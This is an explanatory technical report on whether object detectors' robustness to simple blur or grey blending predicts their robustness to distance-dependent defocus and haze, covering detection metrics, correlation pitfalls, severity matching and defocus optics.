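# Whether robustness to simple blur or blending predicts robustness to defocus and haze in object detectors

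## The question and the 2018 person-detection study that raised it

An object detector is a program that marks where certain kinds of things, such as people or cars, appear in a picture. Self-driving cars, drones and farm robots use detectors to avoid collisions. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from example pictures, and most of them are sharp pictures taken on clear days. In use, a lens can drift out of focus or haze can settle over a field, and a detector that finds almost everybody in clear pictures may then start to miss people.

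Waiting for bad conditions to turn up in normal use is a slow way to learn how much worse a detector performs in them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, calculated that if self-driving cars have a critical mishap once in 100 million miles, a developer has to drive three to ten times that far to show it. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Seeking out haze is quicker, but according to NRTK's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial for software that degrades test pictures, field data is the gold standard for judging robustness but is expensive to collect for every condition that matters.

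As a shortcut, engineers take clear pictures in which people are already marked, degrade them by computer, and run the detector again. The simplest ways to degrade a picture are to blur all of it by the same amount or to blend all of it with flat grey. Both take a few lines of code and need only the picture. Defocus and haze are more complicated because their effect on an object depends on its distance from the camera. The question is whether a detector's result under the simple operation predicts its result under the physical effect. The simple test is called the *proxy*, and the effect it stands for is the *target*. In 2018, a team at Carnegie Mellon University asked roughly this question about detectors that look for people, and its answer was a qualified yes.

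### What a detector outputs and how to score it

For each picture, a detector outputs a list of rectangles called bounding boxes, each with a label (such as "person") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is best read as a ranking. A box scored 0.9 is a stronger candidate than one scored 0.4, but boxes scored 0.9 are not necessarily correct 90% of the time.

Testers score a detector's output by comparing its boxes with boxes that human annotators drew. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5, the conventional threshold for a correct detection of a pedestrian. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues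 (2017) consider that threshold too strict for robots that only need to detect whether someone is present, and too lenient for robots that must interact with the person. The threshold matters particularly for blur because a detector may still respond to a blurred figure but place the box badly. Under a strict threshold, that box counts as two errors, a missed person and a false detection.

The operator also has to choose a confidence threshold, below which the system ignores boxes. In a test set of 1,000 pictures containing 500 people, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 might find 350 of the people and produce 5 false boxes, which is a miss rate of 30 per cent at 0.005 false positives per image. With a threshold of 0.3, it might find 450 people and produce 100 false boxes, which is a miss rate of 10 per cent at 0.1 false positives per image. Since both rates depend on the threshold, researchers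 vary it across its whole range and plot the miss rate against false positives per image. They put false positives on a logarithmic axis because the values of interest span several powers of ten.

Average precision is the most common way to summarize such a sweep in one number. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Many benchmarks also average the result over several values of the overlap required to count a box as correct.

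The number is convenient, but it has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It combines results from all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in a vehicle, and it depends on how many pictures in the test set contain no people. In the example above, precision at the lower threshold is 450 out of 550, or 82 per cent. If 1,000 pictures without people were added and the same detector produced false boxes at the same rate, precision would fall to 69 per cent, while false positives per image would stay at 0.1.

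For their benchmark of person detectors, Pezzementi and colleagues therefore defined an average detection rate that covers only the settings a vehicle might plausibly use. They measured the share of people found at nine false-positive rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one false positive per thousand images to one per ten. They repeated this at five overlap thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and averaged all the results. For a camera that takes 7.5 images a second, the range runs from about one false positive every two minutes to about one a second. They considered this reasonable for an automated system that suitably filters the detector's output.

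The IEEE glossary of software terms defines robustness, which is separate from any of these scores, as the degree to which a component functions correctly under invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) divides that definition into how accurate a detector is and how stable its performance stays as the video gets worse. The second part is the useful one for blur and haze, and robustness in this sense is how much of its clean-picture performance a detector keeps when the picture degrades. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tested standard detectors on a large set of artificial corruptions, and their performance fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of the original.

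A detector can be more robust than another and still be the worse choice. Suppose one detector's score falls from 0.80 on clean pictures to 0.48 on blurred ones, while another's falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The second is more robust because it keeps 70 per cent of its score rather than 60 per cent, but the first still scores higher on the blurred pictures. Reports that give robustness as a ratio should therefore include the raw scores.

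The ratio also means little without the *severity*, which is how strongly the image was degraded. Static benchmarks usually apply a fixed suite of degradations at a few levels, such as low, medium and high (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026). Testing at more levels gives a curve of performance against severity. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes plateaus in this curve, where the detector has already lost the information it needs and further damage changes nothing, and crossover points, where one model overtakes another as the damage grows. If two detectors' curves cross, which one does better in a single-severity test depends on the severity chosen.

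### Two pairs of image operations

The word *mutator* comes from software testing, where it means a routine that alters an input to see whether the program still works. Image mutators fall into two groups according to the information they require.

A *simple mutator* needs only the image and usually changes every part of it in the same way. A *contextual mutator* also uses information about the scene, usually the distance to each pixel, to imitate a physical effect. This report compares two pairs of mutators, simple blur with defocus and simple blending with haze.

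The first pair is Gaussian blur and defocus. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the width of the averaging is the same across the image. A lens focuses at one distance, and the blur grows as objects get nearer or farther than that distance. Defocus blur also has a different shape from Gaussian blur. If two workers stand in an orchard row, one at 10 metres and one at 40, Gaussian blur smears both by the same number of pixels. A lens focused at 10 metres keeps the near worker sharp and blurs the far one, and a lens focused at 40 metres does the reverse. A contextual defocus mutator can reproduce either case if it has each worker's distance.

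The other pair is a uniform blend and haze. A uniform blend moves every pixel the same proportion of the way towards a flat grey, so the picture loses contrast evenly. In haze, the proportion rises with distance because there is more air between the camera and a far object. The worker at 10 metres may look almost normal while the one at 40 metres fades into the background. Any single blend setting will therefore fade the near worker too much or the far one too little.

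Contextual mutators need distances, which a single photograph does not record. One common source is a stereo camera, which has two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one, so a program that matches points across them can work out how far away each point is. This requires a second calibrated camera at the time of recording, and many of the pictures developers already have were taken without one. Of three well-known collections of urban pedestrian pictures that Pezzementi and colleagues compared in 2017, KITTI has stereo pictures throughout, Daimler has them only in its test set, and Caltech has none. A developer with pictures like Caltech's can run a Gaussian blur test but not a stereo-based defocus test, so it would be useful in practice if the first predicted the results of the second.

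Contextual mutators are still simulations. Errors in the distance estimates carry over into the simulated image, and a haze model may omit some effects of real haze. So even if robustness to a simple mutator predicts robustness to a contextual one, it may not predict robustness to real fog.

### From orchards to haze

The Carnegie Mellon team worked at the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), a laboratory that builds robots for farms, mines and other rough places. Its research on detecting people grew out of work on self-driving tractors. NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture* describes a group of tractors that had driven themselves more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard. A key limitation of that system was detecting people who were behind branches and weeds or lying on the ground. Pezzementi and colleagues cite a survey that found tractors to be the leading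 cause of death in farming, with run-overs causing nearly a quarter of the tractor deaths.

In *People in the weeds* (2015), the group took three detection algorithms from research on city pedestrians and ran them on footage from an autonomous tractor. It followed this with a much larger benchmark two years later. Over three years, the group had driven a tractor through an orange grove in Florida and a pickup truck through an apple orchard in Pennsylvania, each with a pair of stereo cameras 20 centimetres apart on the roof. Eleven people stood, crouched and walked in front of the vehicles, and the group used a mannequin for falls. The benchmark has 76,662 labelled images with people and 19,262 without.

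Pezzementi and colleagues tested four detectors on it. RPN+BF and MS-CNN had done well on city streets, DetectNet was a generic product from the chip maker NVIDIA, and Multiscale Foveal Context was the team's own design, which uses more of the picture around each candidate. The team's detector did much better than the others, especially on people who appeared small in the picture, even though small figures are far more common in the city data used to develop the other methods. The convenient city tests were a poor guide to how well the detectors would perform where they would be used.

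Other members of the laboratory came to the problem from software testing. Koopman's talk describes a project that fed robots a mixture of normal and exceptional inputs and watched for unsafe behaviour. One robot received "infinity" as a joint angle and began swinging its arm in circles. This kind of test suits ordinary control software, where an engineer can define which inputs are valid, but nobody can define every valid picture of a person. Degrading real pictures step by step applies the same idea to perception, because the person is still where the annotator drew the box and so the right answer is already known.

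*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, August 2018) tested several state-of-the-art person detectors against a range of common, simple image degradations and two new contextual ones, haze and defocus, that both use stereo data. According to the abstract, both kinds of degradation sometimes made performance collapse even though a human viewer could barely perceive the change. The abstract also says that robustness to the contextual degradations could "in some cases" be predicted without the stereo data.

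The abstract does not name the dataset, the performance measure or all the detectors tested. The orchard benchmark would have been an obvious choice of dataset, since the same group produced it a year earlier and it has the necessary stereo pairs, but its numbers come from the group's 2017 evaluation and may not apply to the 2018 experiments.

MS-CNN was certainly one of the detectors tested. A blog post announcing the paper, also titled *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), reproduces a figure of people whom MS-CNN nearly stopped detecting under moderate blur and haze. For each person, the figure gives the score of the detector's box before and after the change, and the number of false positives per image that an operator would have to accept to keep that box. That number rises by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

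Suppose a person's box initially outscores all but one false box per thousand pictures. If the rate of false boxes that must be accepted to keep that person rises by three orders of magnitude, the operator gets about one false box per picture. If it rises by five, the operator gets about a hundred per picture. No vehicle could work like that, because it would constantly brake for things that aren't there. The detector still produces a box for each of these people, but the box scores so low relative to the false ones that any workable threshold discards it.

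The caption describes these pictures as the ones with the *largest* change for MS-CNN, so the factor of a thousand or more is an extreme and doesn't represent the average person in the test set. Most people's detection scores could have dropped very little. The figure shows that moderate damage can make a confident detection useless, which a safety engineer has reason to care about even if it is rare. It does not show how often this happens, or whether the people missed under a simple blur are the same ones missed under defocus.

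A slide in Koopman's talk, two months after the conference, covers the same line of research. It presents a Gaussian blur experiment as a synthetic equipment fault and notes that defocus and haze are "similarly a significant issue". That supports a weak kind of agreement between the simple and the physical versions, in that both do serious harm. They could still differ in how much harm they do, or in which detector they harm more.

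Six of the eight authors returned to the subject with three new colleagues in *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021), published in *Field Robotics*. The claim about prediction, though, comes from the 2018 abstract, and its meaning depends heavily on how one reads "in some cases".

The natural reading is that results under a simple mutator successfully predicted results under a contextual one. This may have worked for only one of the two pairs, or for both pairs but only with certain detectors or over part of the range of severities. The abstract does not specify which. Nor does it give the standard of success, which might have been a close match in the amount of performance lost or merely the same ranking of detectors. It does establish that prediction without distance data is sometimes possible, but it does not state a general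 rule. A developer who blurs some pictures and infers that a detector will survive a badly focused lens therefore needs further evidence that the prediction holds in that case.

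## What it means for one robustness test to predict another

A Gaussian blur test could predict several things about how object detectors perform when a lens is out of focus. *Level prediction* is forecasting how much performance a detector will lose, *rank prediction* is forecasting which of several detectors will do better, and *case prediction* is forecasting which individual objects a detector will miss. A proxy can be good at one of these and poor at the others, so *proxy transfer*, the extent to which results on the proxy predict results on the target, has to be measured separately for each.

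### Levels, ranks and cases

Level prediction matters when somebody has to accept or reject a particular detector. Suppose a maker of farm robots will accept a loss of at most 10 points in detection rate when the lens drifts out of focus. The maker needs to know whether the loss will be 8 points or 16, so the relevant statistic is the prediction error, the predicted loss minus the measured loss. The mean absolute error gives the typical size of the error, and the mean signed error shows whether the proxy systematically underestimates the loss. Both averages are more reliable when they come from more detectors. Errors matter most when the predicted loss is near the limit. A two-point error can reverse the decision if the predicted loss is 9 points, but not if it is 4.

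A developer choosing between detectors only needs the proxy to rank them in the same order as the target, which is usually measured with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of detectors that the two tests put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ignoring ties). It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the same order, which is easier to interpret.

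In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) tested about 70 image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, on two kinds of blur. One was a uniform disc, a common stand-in for defocus, and the other imitated lens faults such as astigmatism. The average tau between the disc ranking and the lens-fault rankings was 0.276, so about 64 per cent of pairs were in the same order. Using the disc test to choose between two of these classifiers would therefore pick the one that was worse on lens-fault blur more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Tau ignores the size of the differences, though, so some of those reversals may involve classifiers that were almost tied.

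Case prediction is for finding dangerous scenes, for example to decide which situations to stage on a test track. It calls for a two-by-two table. Here is an invented one for 1,000 people in a test set:

| | Found in defocus | Missed in defocus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in blur | 780 | 60 | 840 |
| Missed in blur | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

This proxy is an excellent level predictor, since it predicts a miss rate of 16 per cent and the true rate is 15, but it is a mediocre case predictor. The blur test flags only 90 of the 150 people whom the detector misses in defocus. The two tests agree on 870 people out of 1,000, but a proxy that never flagged anybody would agree with the target on 850. Two more useful measures are the share of dangerous cases that the proxy catches (90 of 150) and the share of its warnings that are correct (90 of 160). If the two sets of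 misses were unrelated, only about 24 people would be in both, so the blur test does provide information about who is at risk.

Whether a detector finds or misses a person depends on the confidence threshold. The figure from *Putting image manipulations in context* instead shows how many false positives per image must be accepted to keep detecting a given person, which doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance. A tester could compare that number under blur and under defocus for each person.

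### A perfect correlation and a failed detector

Researchers often report proxy transfer as a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely data points follow a straight line. In the following invented example, five detectors each lose exactly twice as many points under defocus as under Gaussian blur, and the limit is a loss of ten points.

| Detector | Loss in blur | Loss in defocus | Blur test | Defocus test |
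|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | pass | pass |
| B | 4 | 8 | pass | pass |
| C | 6 | 12 | pass | fail |
| D | 8 | 16 | pass | fail |
| E | 12 | 24 | fail | fail |

The Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1, so a developer who only wants the most robust of the five detectors can run the blur test and correctly choose A. However, C and D pass the blur test but fail in defocus, which is *false assurance*. The blur test also underestimates the defocus loss for every detector, by 6.4 points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it is 1 for points on any rising straight line. The blur loss could be used as an estimate of the defocus loss without correction only if the points lay on the line where the two losses are equal.

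If the developer knew about the factor of two, they could correct for it by halving the limit on the blur test to five points. But they can only learn the factor by testing some detectors on the target, and they then have to assume that it also holds for the next detector.

### Correlations across images and across models

A correlation also depends on what each point represents. In some studies, each point is an image and all the results come from one model, while in others each point is a model, with its results averaged over many images.

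Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) took the first approach in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. They built a set of mutators that use scene geometry, including fog and focus blur, and compared them with an older set of flat ones by correlating the errors each mutator caused in a single network, which estimates which way each surface in a picture faces. The average correlation between a flat mutator and a geometric one was 0.30, about the same as the 0.32 between two flat mutators. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared largely the same two families across 61 object detectors. It used each detector's mean average precision over all the mutators in a family and found a very strong correlation between the families.

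These results come from different tasks, but they would be compatible even if the tasks were the same. Variation across images comes from the scene, such as the object's size and distance and the clutter in the background, while variation across models comes from architecture and training. Suppose detector P loses 2, 4 and 6 points of confidence on three pictures in blur, and 4, 8 and 12 on the same pictures in defocus. Detector Q loses 4, 8 and 12 in blur and 2, 4 and 6 in defocus. Within each detector, the losses in blur and defocus correlate perfectly across pictures. But P is more robust in blur and Q is more robust in defocus, so choosing between them by the blur test would give the detector that is less robust in defocus.

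A blur test can also predict detectors' average losses and ranking under defocus exactly, yet get the order of losses across individual pictures backwards. For example, detector R might lose 2, 4 and 6 points on three pictures under blur, and 6, 4 and 2 on the same pictures under defocus. Detector S might lose 12, 14 and 16 points under blur, and 16, 14 and 12 under defocus. The average loss is the same in both tests, 4 points for R and 14 for S, but each detector's blur and defocus losses have a correlation of −1 across pictures.

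### How clean accuracy produces a correlation

A more common problem with correlations across models is that good models tend to do well on most tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on unfamiliar data closely tracked accuracy on familiar data for a wide range of models and types of change, although less closely for some synthetic corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found a strong correlation between its detectors' scores on clean images and their worst scores under corruption. If scores under blur and scores under defocus both follow clean scores, they will also follow each other, even if resistance to blur has nothing to do with resistance to defocus.

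Four invented detectors show how far this can go:

| Detector | Clean score | Score in blur | Score in defocus | Share kept in blur | Share kept in defocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 12 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| G | 40 | 28 | 16 | 70% | 40% |
| H | 60 | 36 | 30 | 60% | 50% |
| J | 80 | 56 | 32 | 70% | 40% |

The correlation between the blurred and the defocused scores is 0.91, and the two rankings are identical. But the correlation between the shares of their clean scores that the detectors keep under blur and under defocus is −1, because detectors that lose less to blur lose more to defocus. A developer could have got the same ranking from the clean scores alone. A fair test of a proxy therefore measures whether it predicts the target better than the clean score does. The strong correlation across 61 detectors is between raw scores, so some of it, perhaps most, may reflect clean performance.

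One remedy is to correlate the shares of clean accuracy that models keep under each corruption. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) divides a model's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones before comparing corruptions. With a small test set, this division can itself create a false correlation. The clean score is the denominator of both shares, so a model whose clean score is too high by chance will appear less robust in both tests.

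Another remedy is to train networks on one corruption and test them on another. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposed a score for how far two corruptions overlap, meaning that networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. If training on each corruption makes a network more robust to the other, the two probably overlap. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* computed such scores with a single architecture and fixed training settings, which removes many of the differences between models that cause the problem. The scores describe what a network can learn from a corruption, but they don't give the performance loss to expect from a detector that has already been trained.

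Averaging over many corruptions can also hide a bad proxy. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using artificially corrupted pictures and photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. Across models, the average score over all the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score on the real photographs. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 between artificial and real fog. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

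### Matching the severities

The factor of two in the five-detector example may be due simply to the blur being too weak. A stronger blur might have caused the same losses as defocus. Any claim that a detector loses more in defocus than in blur assumes that the two were equally severe, and equal severity can be defined in several ways.

#### Structural similarity

The most common choice is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares a degraded image with the clean original. It takes a small patch *x* of the original and the same patch *y* of the degraded image, and computes

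SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the picture is the average over all patches, and identical pictures score 1. Kar and colleagues used SSIM to align their two sets of mutators. Where a geometric mutator had a flat counterpart, they adjusted its strength until both had the same average SSIM at each of five levels.

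Two corruptions with the same SSIM can do different amounts of damage. If the mean brightness stays the same and the constants are negligible, the SSIM formula reduces to 2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²). A blend that halves the contrast of a patch then scores 0.8, and so does a blur that removes the finest detail and with it a third of the patch's variance. Because the blend keeps every edge at half strength while the blur loses some detail completely, a detector could easily handle one and fail on the other.

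The averaging matters more when comparing simple and contextual mutators. A uniform blur might score 0.8 in every part of a picture. A defocus that leaves the near half untouched and reduces the far half to 0.6 also averages 0.8, but it makes a worker in the far half much harder to see than the uniform blur does.

The same SSIM value also doesn't mean the same thing for every type of corruption. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth, set its blur, weather and colour corruptions to an SSIM of 0.7 but its noise to 0.2, because those values looked about equally strong to people. In a user study with 140 comparisons, participants agreed with the chosen strengths 87 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that SSIM drops steeply after a slight blur and then hardly changes as the blur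 gets stronger. Beyond that initial drop, matching SSIM therefore barely constrains the severity of the blur.

An image-quality score also may not track how accurately a network handles an image. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested four scores that rate an image without comparing it to a clean original. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of them reached 0.599 at separating the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The experiments did not include SSIM, because it does use a clean original, but the paper's theoretical argument that nothing guarantees a link between quality and accuracy covers both types of score.

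#### Sharpness

Optical engineers describe blur with the modulation transfer function, or MTF. For a photograph of black and white stripes, the MTF gives the fraction of the stripes' contrast that survives at each level of fineness. Fineness is measured in cycles per pixel, where a cycle is one black stripe and one white. Engineers often reduce the curve to MTF50, the fineness at which half the contrast is left. A lower MTF50 means a blurrier picture.

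For a Gaussian blur of width σ pixels, the MTF at frequency *f* is exp(−2π²σ²*f*²). It falls to one half at a frequency of about 0.187/σ, called the MTF50, which is 0.094 cycles per pixel at a width of 2 and 0.062 at a width of 3. Values measured from scenes can differ from these. In *SS-SFR*, Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024) blurred computer-generated street scenes and measured the MTF50 from edges in the pictures. It fell from 0.245 without blur to 0.120 at a width of 2, but was still 0.119 at a width of 3, so a tester matching blurs by this measurement would treat the two widths as equal even though the blurs are clearly different. One possible reason is that the method measures only edges it can recognize as suitable, and heavy blur may disqualify the blurriest ones.

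Even a correct MTF50 is only one point on the MTF curve, so blurs of different shapes, such as a disc and a Gaussian, can have the same MTF50 but differ elsewhere on the curve. Müller and colleagues matched each lens-fault blur to the disc more carefully than most, using MTF50 and the area under the MTF curve in four directions, as well as SSIM and pixel-by-pixel error on test charts. They found the weak rank agreement reported above even after this matching.

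#### Physical settings

A tester can instead match the physical situation, for instance a lens focused at 10 metres with a given aperture. This connects the test to the conditions a system will meet, and NRTK's guidance recommends this approach, with parameter ranges chosen from realistic deployment scenarios rather than arbitrary sweeps. But a Gaussian blur has no focus distance, so the tester has to choose a distance at which it should agree with the defocus. With the lens focused at 10 metres, matching at 10 metres gives no Gaussian blur, which makes defocus look far more harmful than blur. Matching at 40 metres gives a strong blur that also covers the near worker, who should be sharp, and this can make defocus look less harmful than blur.

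Equal increases in a physical parameter can cause unequal losses in performance. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting programs, the blur parameter for distant defocus tripled from the lightest level to the heaviest, while the loss of performance rose tenfold, from 17.71 to 181.89 per cent. For several of the other 22 corruptions, the loss changed far less between levels.

### Comparing whole curves

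Since no match is clearly the right one, a result from a single pair of settings is fragile. The tables of Müller and colleagues contain a good example. They trained a standard classifier, DenseNet161, and tested it on the disc blur and on coma, a lens fault that smears each point into a comet shape. Its accuracy at five matched severities, in per cent, was:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
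| Disc | 55.5 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 14.5 |
| Coma | 54.3 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 23.8 | 20.6 |

The disc test slightly understates the harm of coma at severity 3 but overstates it by six points at severity 5, so a tester who used only one severity would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Both studies that found strong average correlations, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* and the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, used only severity 3 for their artificial corruptions.

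A safer method is to run both mutators at many settings and compare the curves. For each defocus setting, the tester finds the Gaussian width that lowers a given detector's score by the same number of points. If that width is about the same for every detector, the mutators differ only in scale, and the tester can correct for this once, as with the factor of two. But if a defocus setting lowers one detector's score as much as a blur of width 2 and another's as much as a blur of width 4, the mutators differ in more than scale, and no single blur width will predict both losses.

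The middle of the curves deserves the most weight. Any two mutators give matching results at the ends, since every detector keeps its clean score with almost no degradation and finds nothing with extreme degradation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports near-total failure for some of its motion-blur and fog corruptions, and a ranking of detectors that have all failed is mostly noise. NRTK's guidance warns about cliffs, where performance collapses within a small range of settings. If performance collapses at a slightly lower severity for defocus than for blur, the average gap between the curves can be small while the gap at one realistic setting is very large.

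Averaging over detectors can hide a sudden drop in one detector's performance, so each detector needs its own pair of curves. In *CrowdCC*, every corruption did more damage at each higher level on average, but according to the benchmark's documentation, this may not hold for every model or image. More curves also give a tester more chances to pick a flattering match afterwards. NRTK recommends deciding how large a loss is unacceptable before running the experiment, and it makes sense to fix the rule for pairing severities in advance too.

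## How a Gaussian blur differs from defocus

Blurring spreads each point of a picture into a small patch called the *point spread function*. The patch is a soft-edged spot for a Gaussian blur and roughly an evenly lit disc for an out-of-focus lens.

### The kernel and the blur circle

To apply a Gaussian blur, a tester chooses a width σ in pixels and computes the kernel, which is the grid of weights for averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The weight at *x* pixels across and *y* pixels down from the centre is

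G(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

The software cuts the grid off where the weights become negligible, usually three or four widths from the centre, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. At a width of 3, the weight is about 0.018 at the centre and about 0.002 six pixels away.

Defocus starts with the lens. Light from a point in the scene enters through the whole aperture, which is the opening of the lens, and leaves as a cone that narrows to a tip behind it. If the sensor sits exactly at the tip, the point is sharp. If the sensor is too near or too far, it cuts across the cone and records a disc, known as the blur circle or circle of confusion. For an idealized thin lens, similar triangles give the diameter of the disc:

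*c* = *A* · (|*d* − *d*_f| / *d*) · *f* / (*d*_f − *f*)

Here *A* is the aperture diameter, *d* the distance to the object, *d*_f the distance at which the lens is focused, and *f* the focal length.

A small wide-angle camera might have a focal length of 6 mm, an aperture of 3 mm and pixels 3 µm wide. With the lens focused at 5 metres, an object at 20 metres has a blur circle of 3 × 0.75 × 6/4,994 = 0.0027 mm, or 0.9 pixel. If the lens slips about 0.07 mm away from the sensor, roughly the width of a human hair, it is focused at 0.5 metres instead, and the same object has a blur circle of 3 × 0.975 × 6/494 = 0.0355 mm, or about 12 pixels.

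| Object distance | Blur in pixels, focused at 5 m | Blur in pixels, wrongly focused at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 2 m | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| 5 m | 0 | 10.9 |
| 20 m | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| Very far away | 1.2 | 12.1 |

This camera hardly blurs anything beyond 2 metres when it is focused correctly. When it is misfocused, it blurs everything, but the blur widths at 5 metres and 20 metres differ by less than a pixel. A Gaussian blur of constant width imitates the defocus in the right-hand column poorly for someone standing 1 metre away, but fairly well for people farther away.

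Software can set the size and shape of the patch separately. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robotics, computes a blur diameter for each pixel from its distance and then offers either a Gaussian or a uniform kernel of that size, so a Gaussian blur can depend on distance. NRTK's *Target Out of Focus Simulation Module* is a simple mutator despite its name, because it ignores distance. Its main setting is the radius of the blur spot, and its documentation states that the blur is the same across the image.

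### When distance stops mattering

A lens focused at its *hyperfocal distance* keeps everything from half that distance to the horizon acceptably sharp, so photographers use this distance to decide where to focus a lens they cannot refocus for each picture. If "acceptably sharp" means a blur circle at most one pixel wide, the hyperfocal distance is about *A* · *f* divided by the pixel width. For the example camera, that is 18 mm² / 0.003 mm, or about 6 metres.

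Even when a lens is badly out of focus, the blur circle of an object beyond the hyperfocal distance differs in size by less than a pixel from that of a very distant object. In the thin-lens formula, the difference for an object at distance *d* is at most about *A* · *f* / *d*, wherever the lens is focused. At 20 metres it is 0.3 pixel, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

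Müller and colleagues left distance out of the lens blurs in their 2023 study of classifiers. Their justification was that car cameras have a hyperfocal distance of several metres, so most of what a car has to detect lies beyond it. This argument is weaker for a farm robot with people working beside it.

Defocus blur also depends heavily on the lens, because the size of the blur circle is roughly proportional to focal length times aperture. When the example camera is focused on the orchard worker at 10 metres, the worker at 40 metres blurs by less than half a pixel, too little to notice. A 50 mm lens with a 25 mm aperture and the same pixel size would blur the far worker by about 31 pixels. The hyperfocal distance of this lens is over 400 metres, so in practice its blur always depends on distance.

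This may explain why *Putting image manipulations in context* found that robustness to defocus could be predicted without stereo data "in some cases". If most of the people in the test pictures were beyond the hyperfocal distance, a defocus mutator would have blurred them by nearly the same amount, as a Gaussian blur does. The abstract doesn't give the lens or the distances, so this is only a possibility.

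### What a disc and a Gaussian let through

Even when every object is equally blurred, the disc and the Gaussian have different shapes. To compare them fairly, a tester can give both the same variance, a measure of how far each spreads the light. A disc of radius *R* has a variance of *R*²/4 in each direction, so the matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of *R*/2. A disc 12 pixels across therefore matches a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The Gaussian is twice as strong as the disc at the centre, and about 14 per cent of its weight lies outside the disc's rim.

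The modulation transfer function from the previous section gives the share of contrast that survives at each fineness of detail, but it ignores whether light and dark have changed places. The *optical transfer function* keeps that information. For patches that are symmetrical about their centre, like these two, it is simply the same quantity with a sign. For a disc of diameter *D* pixels it is 2J₁(π*Df*) / (π*Df*), where *f* is now the frequency in cycles per pixel and J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that dies away as it goes. For the matched pair it gives:

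| Cycles per pixel | Pixels per stripe pair | Contrast left by the disc | Contrast left by the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 40 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.050 | 20 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.075 | 13 | 28% | 37% |
| 0.102 | 10 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.136 | 7 | −13% | 4% |
| 0.223 | 4.5 | 6% | under 0.1% |

A Gaussian blur and a defocus disc affect coarse detail almost identically. Near 0.10 cycles per pixel, the disc removes all contrast, while the Gaussian keeps about 16 per cent. Just beyond that frequency, the disc reverses contrast, so light stripes come out dark and dark ones light, whereas the Gaussian only reduces it. *Manifestation of aberrations in full-field optical coherence tomography* (2021) describes the same reversal in an out-of-focus microscope.

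If a fence 20 metres from the example camera has a slat every 10 centimetres, its pattern repeats every 10 pixels in the image. With the lens wrongly focused at 0.5 metres, the defocus disc almost erases the slats, while the matched Gaussian leaves about a sixth of their contrast. If the fence has a slat every 7.5 centimetres instead, the disc makes the slats appear faintly where the gaps should be.

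The MTF50 doesn't reveal any of this, since it is 0.059 cycles per pixel for the disc and 0.062 for the Gaussian.

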